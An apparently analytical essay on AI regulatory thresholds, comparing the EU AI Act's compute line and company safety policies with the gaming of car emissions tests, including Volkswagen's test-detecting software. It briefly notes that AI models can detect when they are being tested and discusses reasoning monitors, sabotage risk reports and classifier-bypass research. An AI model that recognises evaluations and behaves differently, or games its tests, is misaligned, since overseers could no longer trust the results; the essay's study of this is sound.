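Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimate that about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025. They forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. They projected that the world's total AI computation would grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year, assumed that 30 to 40 per cent of it would go to training models for release, and divided that share among models of different sizes as developers had done from 2017 to 2023. The median is probably too low because their data cover only notable models. But the forecast may also include models the Act doesn't cover, since some may never reach the European market and the Act may not apply to image generators.

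This forecast dates from early 2025 and needs checking against current counts before anyone uses it to argue for a new threshold. The most relevant source would be the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and keep up to date. The list would not match the forecast exactly, because Kumar and Manning counted models above the line, whereas the list should include designated models below it and exclude those whose developers successfully rebutted the presumption.

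If Kumar and Manning's median forecast is right, raising the threshold tenfold to 10^26 FLOP would cut the number of models above it at the end of 2028 by only about half, to 81. They also consider a threshold set at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. If the largest run used 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^26. Their median forecast is that this rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028.

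A relative line suits the Act's definition, which refers to the most advanced models, and it gives people no permanent number to treat as a mark of safety. But setting it requires knowing the size of the largest training run, which companies often keep secret. A developer planning a model also couldn't be sure which rules would apply, since a rival's larger run might raise the line before release. And a model could drop below the line without becoming any safer. Hooker instead proposes a threshold at some percentile of the models released each year, based on several measures and not compute alone. But the release of many small models would lower that threshold even if the top models hadn't changed.

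### Pressure to move the line

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and leaves officials to decide when that is. The Commission can do this without reopening the whole law by adopting a delegated act, a legal instrument based on powers the Act gives it.

France asked for the threshold to be updated in January 2025 (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). By July, France and Germany were pushing to raise it to ease the burden on local firms (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). France has an obvious interest because its leading developer is Mistral AI. LexisNexis cites an Epoch AI estimate that puts Mistral's Large 2 above 10^25. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold.

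The Commission's advisers favour regular adjustment. In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's science service, published six outside studies on how to classify models. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed fixed review periods and continuing assessment by experts. Another of the six, *A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes relying less on compute and combining results from many benchmarks into a small number of capability scores. Regulators could use these scores to judge directly whether a model is among the most advanced, but only once there was a model to test.

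The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, however, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. As of 27 July 2026, the official text still set the threshold at 10^25.

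The Commission, like California, has reasons to move the line in either direction. Heim and Koessler note that more efficient training is a reason to lower it, while the growing number of smaller companies above it is a reason to raise it. This conflict explains the delay better than anchoring does, because governments and experts have openly challenged the number for nearly two years. Keeping 10^25 avoids the choice and gives developers a predictable rule, but the rule then covers more models every year without anyone having decided that it should.

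It is unclear whether any developer has rebutted the presumption or withheld a model from Europe because of it. The Commission has to protect trade secrets in the files it receives, so a rebuttal could succeed or fail without much publicity. A late European launch would be weak evidence of withholding, since companies also delay products over privacy and competition law. Withholding a model from European customers would not necessarily avoid the duties. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that companies never release publicly. The Commission's guidelines support this, because they treat a model as on the European market if a company uses it internally for work essential to a product or service it provides to others.

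## Car emissions tests and the gap between passing and being clean

Outsiders have no good way to check how much compute an AI developer used. Cars are easier to check because anyone with the right instruments can measure their exhaust or fuel use. Researchers in Europe have done this for years alongside the official laboratory tests, and their records show how far a test result can diverge from the quantity it is supposed to measure.

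### The test and the limits

Before selling a new model in the European Union, a manufacturer needs type approval, an official certificate that the design meets the rules. To check emissions, a technician puts a sample car on a kind of treadmill and drives it through a fixed series of speeds and accelerations while instruments analyse the exhaust. From the 1990s until 2017, this series was the New European Driving Cycle.

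The test covers two kinds of emission, with different limits. Nitrogen oxides (NOx) damage people's health, and every car must stay below a set amount. Carbon dioxide (CO2) rises in proportion to the fuel a car burns, and the limit applies to the average of all the new cars a manufacturer sells in a year. The EU adopted its first CO2 limit in 2009 and phased it in between 2012 and 2015. Reynaert (2020), in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, gives the rule, with weight in kilograms:

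Limit in grams per kilometre = 130 + 0.046 × (average weight of the manufacturer's cars − 1,370)

A manufacturer whose cars weighed 1,570 kg on average could emit about 139 grams per kilometre (g/km). One that exceeded its limit by 16 g/km would have owed a penalty of €1,280 on every car it sold.

### A gap that grew from 8 to 39 per cent

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, tracks the gap between official and on-road CO2 emissions as a percentage of the official figure. A car with an official figure of 100 g/km that emits 140 g/km on the road has a gap of 40 per cent. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) combined records of about 1.3 million cars in eight countries, from sources such as company fuel cards, drivers' own logs and magazine road tests. The average gap for new cars rose from about 8 per cent in 2001 to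 39 per cent in 2017. The 2017 edition had put the gap at about 9 per cent in 2001 and 42 per cent in 2016.

Over the same period the official average fell 30 per cent, from 170 to 119 g/km. Adding the gap to each figure gives on-road averages of roughly 184 and 165 g/km, a fall of only 10 per cent.

Faster driving or more use of air conditioning, which testers leave off in the laboratory, can hardly explain how much the gap has grown. A Swiss motoring club, which says that its driver and driving style have stayed the same, found almost no gap in 1996 and one of 35 per cent in 2017, though it tests only about 20 cars a year, so the exact figures are uncertain. Tietge and colleagues also found that the gap tended to jump when a manufacturer redesigned a model, as one would expect if engineers were designing for the test.

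*Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) used the fuel records of more than 250,000 drivers in the Netherlands to measure the gap between official and on-road fuel consumption. The gap was small and fairly stable for cars built before 2007, but exceeded 50 per cent for 2014 models. In 2007 the European Commission announced the CO2 limit, and several countries soon began to tax cars according to their official emissions. The same test had already supplied the fuel figures in advertisements for about a decade, so the gap widened most once a low score saved manufacturers and buyers money. This is an example of Goodhart's law, though the ICCT's series is less clear-cut because its gap was already growing before 2007.

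### How much of the improvement was real

The average official emissions figure for new cars fell by 14 per cent between 2007 and 2011. Manufacturers could have achieved this by making smaller cars, changing prices to sell more of their efficient models, fitting better technology or gaming the test. Reynaert found that the weight, size and power of the cars sold hardly changed, which leaves better technology and gaming as explanations.

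To separate gaming from better technology, Reynaert estimated how much emissions fell each year for cars of the same weight, size and power, first with official figures and then with on-road figures. After 2007, the annual improvement rose by about 2.5 percentage points in the official figures but only about 0.7 in the on-road figures. Reynaert attributes 70 per cent of the extra improvement to gaming and 30 per cent to better technology. These shares apply only to the extra improvement after 2007, not to the whole 14 per cent fall, because some of that fall continued an older trend.

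Reynaert then used a model of the car market to estimate the effect of the EU limit alone, without the national taxes that pushed in the same direction. In the simulation, actual emissions fell by 5 per cent, whereas the EU had aimed for 18 per cent. The estimate uses on-road data from one country, mostly from people driving company cars, so exactly how much of the official improvement came from gaming and how much from technology is uncertain. The ICCT's larger collection of data also shows that much of the official improvement did not occur in on-road driving.

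Every manufacturer in Reynaert's study still met its full target by 2014, a year before the deadline, so the policy was a complete success if judged only by compliance.

The gap stopped growing after 2015, and in 2017, for the first time on record, average official emissions did not fall. Tietge and colleagues suggest that manufacturers had little reason to lower their figures further after meeting the 2015 target, because the next one was not due until 2020. If so, they treated the target as enough because doing so saved money, not because they believed that level of emissions was safe. Manufacturers may also have run out of ways to exploit the old test, or delayed new models until the rules changed.

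### Lawful optimisation and fraud

Much of this gaming was probably legal, because the European procedure did not expressly forbid manufacturers from modifying the cars they submitted. According to Reynaert and Sallee, manufacturers taped over seams in the bodywork, removed side mirrors and roof racks, and overinflated the tyres. They also paid the laboratories that ran the tests. A technician could measure a modified car accurately and report the result honestly, but the result would be for a car that customers could not buy.

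Volkswagen committed fraud by installing software in its diesel cars that recognised the American NOx test and turned the emission controls fully on only while the test was running. The software used clues such as the position of the steering wheel and how long the engine had been running, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the NOx the standard allowed, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 cars with such software in the United States. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

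American law bans "defeat devices", which bypass or disable a required part of a car's emission controls. Taping a seam does neither. It is less clear whether tuning an engine to run most efficiently at the exact speeds and accelerations of the test still counts as optimisation. Reynaert counts special test software as gaming, along with tape and tyres, so the 70 per cent estimate does not show how much of the gaming was legal.

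Regulators can stop manufacturers from using tape by rewriting the test procedure, but a company willing to cheat could program its software to recognise the new procedure too. To prevent that, regulators need tests that the company cannot predict and penalties large enough to deter cheating.

### Why regulators relied on the laboratory

The Volkswagen case began when the ICCT commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to test three European diesels, two of them Volkswagens, on the road and in the laboratory. The results led the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and California's air regulator (CARB) to investigate. Volkswagen admitted what it had done in September 2015, after the two agencies demanded an explanation, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

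Regulators had good reason to prefer laboratory tests, because a laboratory can repeat the same test on every car and compare the results fairly, while emissions on the road vary with traffic, weather and the driver. The EPA checked some cars after they went on sale, but the standard laboratory tests could not expose software designed to recognise the tests. Outside experts later told the agency's auditors that regulators had missed no clear warning signs, according to Fox Business' *Audit*.

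*Clean up act on car emissions, MEPs tell EU* (EUbusiness, 2017) reported that a European Parliament inquiry found the Commission and national governments had known of problems with diesel emissions for more than a decade. According to European Sources Online, the inquiry concluded that the Volkswagen scandal was part of a much wider problem, the large difference between laboratory and on-road NOx emissions across the industry.

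Authorities kept accepting laboratory results partly for reasons other than a belief that passing cars were clean. National governments were responsible for enforcement, and those with car industries had jobs to protect. Reynaert notes that the Parliament's inquiry blamed these countries for failing to detect and respond to gaming in time. Buyers may also have gained, because gaming lets carmakers comply with a limit cheaply, which helps keep car prices down. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations of the CO2 limit, lower prices were worth more to buyers than accurate fuel figures. That calculation leaves out the harm from the extra emissions, which falls on everyone.

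### A new test, road tests and fuel monitors

In September 2017, the EU began replacing its old driving cycle with the Worldwide Harmonized Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which is closer to normal driving. It also introduced on-road NOx tests, which became mandatory for most new cars in September 2019. In the United States, according to The Hill's *Watchdog*, the EPA now varies its standard tests and measures some cars on the road with portable instruments, which makes it harder for software to detect a test. Evaluators face a similar problem with AI models that can detect when they are being tested.

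Since 2021, new cars in the EU with combustion engines, including hybrids, have also had to carry devices that record fuel use and distance travelled. Manufacturers and national authorities collect the readings, and the European Commission compares them with the official figures. Its *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024) puts the average gap for cars first registered in 2021 at 23.7 per cent for petrol and 18.1 per cent for diesel. Under the old test, the gap was around 40 per cent.

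The gap narrowed mainly because the official figures rose. The Commission estimates that the same car scores about 21 per cent higher on the new test than on the old one. A car that emitted 140 g/km on the road and scored 100 on the old test would score about 121 on the new one. The gap would fall from 40 to 16 per cent, even though the car still emitted 140 g/km on the road.

The Commission's first dataset also covered only 7 per cent of the new cars from 2021, and most of those came from a few manufacturers. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, analysed nearly 8 million cars and adjusted for the number of each type on the market. Excluding plug-in hybrids, they put the gap at 18 per cent for 2021 cars and 19 per cent for 2023 cars. The one-point rise could easily be an error, since readings were available for only about 13 per cent of the 2023 cars,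 but there is no sign that the gap is still closing.

### Plug-in hybrids

The largest remaining gap is for plug-in hybrids, which have both a combustion engine and a battery that the owner can charge. Their official emissions depend on an assumed share of distance driven on electricity. Suppose a car emits 160 g/km with its engine running and nothing on battery power. If the rules assume that owners drive 80 per cent of the distance on the battery, the official figure is 32 g/km. If owners drive only 20 per cent on the battery, the car emits an average of 128 g/km, four times the official figure, even if nobody has gamed the laboratory test.

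According to T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, EU data released in September 2026 show that plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 emitted 145 g/km on the road, compared with an official figure of 24 g/km. Their road emissions were only 14 per cent lower than those of conventional cars. T&E campaigns for stricter rules, but Díaz and colleagues had already found that 2023 models emitted about five times their official figure.

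The EU lowered the assumed share of electric driving for plug-in hybrids in 2025 and plans to lower it again in 2027. Manufacturers want to cancel the 2027 change. A preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend future corrections, according to electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026). Regulators have good measurements of the gap but need political support to act on them.

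### Checking the official figures

Between 2018 and 2023, average official emissions from new cars fell by 28 per cent, but Díaz and colleagues estimate that on-road emissions fell by only 15 per cent. Excluding cars with no exhaust emissions, the official figure fell by 16 per cent and the on-road figure by 1 per cent. Almost all of the on-road improvement therefore came from the switch to electric cars.

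Researchers discovered the gap between test results and road emissions only because they had separate measurements of what cars emitted on the road. A car can stay under the same limit for years while its test result becomes a worse guide to its road emissions. A stricter limit on the same test would give manufacturers even more reason to exploit the test.

EU law requires the Commission to assess by the end of 2026 whether it could use the fuel monitors to adjust each manufacturer's official emissions, starting in 2030. Such an adjustment would give manufacturers a reason both to reduce emissions on the road and to interfere with the monitors. Regulators would then need another source, such as drivers' fuel purchases, to check the readings.

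## Capability thresholds in company safety policies

Each of the leading AI companies publishes its own capability thresholds, designs the tests, interprets the results and can change the policy afterwards. For car emissions, by contrast, European governments set the limits and write the tests. An AI company about to cross one of its own thresholds could change the threshold, though this would do some harm to its reputation.

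### A conditional promise

The companies' policies name capability thresholds and set out how the companies will test for them and which safeguards they will add if a model reaches one. Some safeguards prevent misuse, such as classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and a model's answers for dangerous content. Others protect the model's weights from theft.

Holden Karnofsky, now at Anthropic, developed the idea in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) recalls wanting the policies to act as "forcing functions". A company that has said a model is unsafe to train without a certain protection has a reason to build that protection in time.

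| Policy | Example of a threshold | When the company tests | What it promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | A model can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe | For risk reports every three to six months, and when it releases a significantly more capable model | Classifiers, access controls and security at least as strong as those it introduced in May 2025 |
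| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | "High": a model can give novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical weapons | Before it releases a frontier model | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before release, and during development too if a model reaches the higher "Critical" level |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 (September 2025) | A model can give people with limited resources enough help to cause severe harm with such weapons | At regular intervals, with an alert set below the threshold | Tighter security, and a written safety case that a company committee reviews before general release |

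These thresholds contain no numbers, so evaluators have to decide what counts as "significant" or "meaningful" help, often by choosing a pass mark for a particular test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does quantify severe harm, defining it as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's SB 53 sets a lower threshold for catastrophic risk, at more than 50 people or $1 billion, so a model could meet the state's threshold while falling far short of OpenAI's.

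### The testing numbers that disappeared

Anthropic's first safety policy, published in September 2023, based its testing rules partly on effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra training compute. A developer that uses three times as much compute, with methods that are three times as efficient, increases its effective compute ninefold. Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months. It also wanted a safety margin, so a model that tested below the threshold was supposed to need at least six times more effective compute to become dangerous. The next test would then come before the model reached that point.

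OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's, from May 2024, aimed to test models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, it would double in about four months, quadruple in about seven and a half, and rise sixfold in about ten. At that rate, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's three-month rules would usually have required a test before their compute rules did.

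| Early number | Company | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Test after every fourfold rise in effective compute | Anthropic | Kept in 2024, but gone from the 2026 policy, which schedules risk reports every three to six months |
| Test every three months | Anthropic | Six months' worth of improvements made after training (2024), then the same schedule of risk reports |
| Sixfold margin below the danger level | Anthropic | Informal estimates of how further scaling would change the results |
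| 1 per cent of compute spent on drawing out a model's full abilities | Anthropic | As much effort as a likely attacker would make |
| Test after every doubling of effective compute | OpenAI | Tests before major releases |
| Test after every sixfold rise, or three months of fine-tuning progress | Google DeepMind | Regular "early warning" tests with an alert threshold |

When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it admitted that it had finished its latest tests three days late. It then doubled the interval between tests. Anthropic (2026) says in its policy change log that it did this to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. That is believable, since a company is unlikely to rewrite its policy to excuse a three-day delay.

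More seriously, Anthropic conceded that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin, and that its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence. For a year, readers of the policy could have taken "sixfold" for a measured safety margin when nobody knew how to measure it. Dropping the number made the policy less precise but more accurate about what the tests could show.

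Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds instead of a fixed margin. It sets them below the critical level, so that it can prepare before a model gets there. In 2025 its Gemini 2.5 Pro model reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind did not conclude that the model had reached the critical level, but said it would test more often and speed up work on safeguards. An alert threshold can therefore lead a company to take precautions earlier, but only if the company sets it low enough.

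Most of the numbers in Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concern procedure. For example, the policy requires the company to show its full risk reports to at least 200 employees, and to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Compliance with these requirements is easier to check than whether a model was six times below a danger level, but it indicates much less about how dangerous the model is.

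### Safeguards before proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, which it had reserved for models able to help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had ruled out this ability in every earlier model. It could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model had it.

Anthropic called this a precaution, but its own *Responsible Scaling Policy* left it few alternatives. Since October 2024 the policy had required a positive case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. Under the version in force in May 2025, the company could deploy a model only if it could make that case or had the stronger safeguards in place. Under the 2023 rule, which relied on tests specified in advance, the same uncertainty might have had no consequence. The threshold therefore led Anthropic to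 take precautions earlier, largely because the company had to show that its model was sufficiently far from it.

Anthropic (2026), announcing the next major revision of its safety policy, says the policy pushed it to develop more accurate classifiers for dangerous content. Anthropic is not an impartial judge of its own policy, but the claim is plausible. Classifiers cost money and sometimes block legitimate users, so the company would have been tempted to put them off without a deadline.

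Eight days before the release, however, Anthropic had narrowed the security half of the same standard. The new text no longer required defenses against any sophisticated insiders, whereas the old text had made an exception only for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that the company had quietly weakened its requirements about a week before announcing that they were in effect. Anthropic explained the change by saying that the danger came from large numbers of people getting around the classifiers, and that few employees could affect this danger by stealing a model. That argument may be right, but the timing suggests that the approaching deadline affected the standard as well as the safeguards.

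OpenAI took a similar step two months later, in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, as "High" in biology and chemistry. It had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it gave a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, the same precautionary rating for cybersecurity. Two leading companies had now added safeguards because they were unsure whether a model had reached a threshold, which suggests that this was becoming the norm for models near one.

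A precautionary rating also lets a company add protection without saying whether its model is dangerous. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give governments and competitors a reason to act, but it found that its uncertainty about the danger made for a weak public case. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

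The same difficulty arose with AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it liked. It therefore published a sabotage risk report on the model, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Later that month it rewrote the policy, which no longer has an entry-level threshold.

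### OpenAI's Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out cyber abilities at "Critical", its highest rating, in its unreleased model Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September it decided that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at that level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

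OpenAI had already begun to strengthen its safeguards. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, describes tighter security for its research systems and wider monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the monitoring used about 20 per cent extra compute.

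It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the threshold. OpenAI gave two reasons for the changes, Astra's test results and the break-in at Hugging Face the month before, and the break-in alone might have been enough to prompt them. The announcement of 7 August is better evidence of the threshold's effect, because without a published threshold OpenAI would have had much less reason to tell the public overnight about uncertain results from an unreleased model.

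Constantin also reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. "Critical" is its highest level, so a model even better at hacking than Astra would trigger no further requirements. A rewrite could add another level, but it could also ease requirements that the company now had to meet for the first time. Comparing what the old and new versions would require for Astra will show whether the rewrite made the framework stricter or looser.

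### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model unless it had adequate safeguards for it. It would have had to pause if its models advanced faster than its safety work, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of its safety policy removed that commitment. The policy now lists measures that Anthropic plans to take regardless of what other companies do, and more demanding measures that it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to take alone.

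Anthropic argues that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that governments had been slow to act and that a single company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. It cites a security standard, defined by the research organisation RAND, that aims to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND says that meeting this standard is "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining the policy's higher levels in a way that made compliance easy, but decided that this would undermine the policy's purpose.

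Anthropic says it introduced the May 2025 safeguards at reasonable cost, but that the next level might have been impossible. The company complied with its threshold when that was practical, and rewrote the policy before the more expensive requirements took effect. One company's history cannot establish a general rule, but this is what one would expect if a voluntary threshold makes companies do affordable work sooner but does not bind them when the cost becomes very high.

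Critics saw the revision as a broken promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay, questions how far Anthropic had benefited from people relying on commitments that it then abandoned. In a post defending the revision, Karnofsky argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He concedes that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself. A commenter on the post says that Anthropic employees had encouraged that impression by describing the policy in conversation as an explicit commitment to which people should hold the company.

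Anthropic had the right to revise its promise, but that right made the promise least reliable in the situation for which people wanted it. Anthropic also used that right before the situation arose. It acknowledges in the policy that no developer had yet paused while others pressed ahead with weak protections, though it considered this likely enough to prepare for. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), takes a middle position, favoring honesty about constraints over promises that a company won't keep but raising the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

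Anthropic still promises to delay development in two circumstances. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The second is when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and Anthropic has yet to equal them. Judging whether either condition is met requires knowing what competitors are doing in private, and Anthropic admits in the policy that it will often lack that information.

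On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company's current policy lets it pause whenever it sees fit but did not require this pause. The decision supports Karnofsky's view that a company can be cautious without a binding rule. But the pause is much narrower than the old commitment, which covered training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable.

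### A doubling in the pace of progress

One threshold in Anthropic's policy, for models that automate AI research, includes a number. Such automation could speed up every other danger. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate. The second test also requires that automation plausibly account for much of the doubling and that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

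Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, a doubled rate would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9) in a year. Anthropic compares the current rate with the rate it would expect if AI made no significant contribution to research, and with the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models without such help.

Anthropic has revised this threshold repeatedly in 2026. In April it clarified that it meant doubled progress, not doubled researcher productivity, because doubling the input may not double the progress. In July it also excluded cases where AI tools dramatically speed up progress but other factors offset the gain, so the overall pace stays constant or falls. Anthropic said it wanted to identify the start of runaway self-improvement and had found this hard to define. The July change took effect on the 8th, a week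 before the cut-off date for models covered by its next risk report.

That report, published in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR then reviewed the relevant section with access to the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. On the ninefold baseline, a factor of 1.97 would mean a 76-fold rise in a year, compared with 81-fold for a factor of two. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough for that difference to matter, so "less than two" was technically correct but suggested a clearer result than the evidence supported.

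METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

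On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Counting expectations makes sense, because the research behind a faster trend is finished by the time the trend appears in test scores. But outsiders cannot check the forecast. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

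Anthropic had already begun much of what it promises in the policy to do at this threshold. It had launched its ambitious security research projects by April. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October, almost three months early, it completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons classifiers. The threshold may have led Anthropic to take precautions sooner, or Anthropic may have set requirements it already expected to meet. The policy says these goals should be "ambitious, yet achievable", which fits either explanation.

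### What the companies copied

Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of its own. OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind eight. Raman and colleagues found that the three frameworks covered much the same dangers, including mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously.

Some of the wording has spread too. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, gives the example of a model that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use such weapons. Anthropic's policy contains the same phrase. That is good evidence of copying, but it doesn't show that companies simply followed Anthropic, since METR had helped develop the basic idea and the 16 companies that made commitments in Seoul had all agreed to define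 thresholds.

The numbers did not converge in the same way. The three companies' thresholds for testing were two-, four- and sixfold increases in effective compute. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a doubling of the pace of progress, whereas one of OpenAI's tests for "Critical" is roughly a fivefold speed-up that lasts for several months. Later figures should have been closer to the first published one if it had been a strong anchor or focal point, but three companies are too few to rule out a weaker influence.

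Companies have also disagreed about which dangers to include. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025 because persuasion did not fit the new definition of severe harm. The earlier "Critical" level for persuasion had described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz found the company's reasoning unconvincing. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation.

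The same revision allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's earlier policies had contained a similar warning, so the companies' exceptions, like their thresholds, had become similar.

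These clauses weaken the thresholds as a minimum standard. If each company may relax its safeguards when another falls short, the least careful serious competitor can lower the standard for everyone. OpenAI's written conditions limit this, but OpenAI would decide whether it had met them.

Competition can also raise standards. Anthropic reports that some other companies have adopted classifiers similar to its own to guard against biological weapons. If a rival has a clearly better safeguard, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, provided it can do so at similar cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model in the meantime. Amodei adds that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice and tell the companies they turned down, those companies become more interested in the practice.

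### From company policy to law

Lawmakers have adopted capability thresholds but have mostly let companies choose them. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amending SB 53 to require developers to include capability thresholds in their safety plans and disclose when a model exceeded one. As enacted, the law requires large developers to describe how they define and assess such thresholds, which may have several tiers. It does not specify how dangerous a model must be to reach one.

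The EU's code of practice, which developers can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, is more specific. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. Anthropic had dropped a similar commitment in March 2025, when it stopped promising to define tests for the next safety level before its models reached the current one. The code also says that signatories may proceed only if they judge a model's risks acceptable. Anthropic signed the code, so in Europe it remains committed to something like the pause it removed from its own policy, although it chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk.

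Companies now keep their legal promises separate from their broader policies. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May that applies parts of its Preparedness Framework to California and European requirements. One likely reason is that California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety framework they publish, so an ambitious promise can become a legal liability.

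The first public dispute of this kind concerned OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's law by releasing the model without the misalignment protections that its framework required at the "High" level for cybersecurity. These protections guard against a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the protections only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

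## Pass marks in evaluations of dangerous capability

Anthropic words its capability thresholds loosely, but in May 2025 it published unusually precise pass marks. It published them along with the results of a trial that measured how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Such trials were rare. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one at Anthropic and none at six other AI companies.

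### The weapons-planning trial

Anthropic recruited participants through two contractors, SepalAI and Mercor, and divided them into groups of eight to ten. Participants had up to two days to draft a detailed plan. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric covering the main steps.

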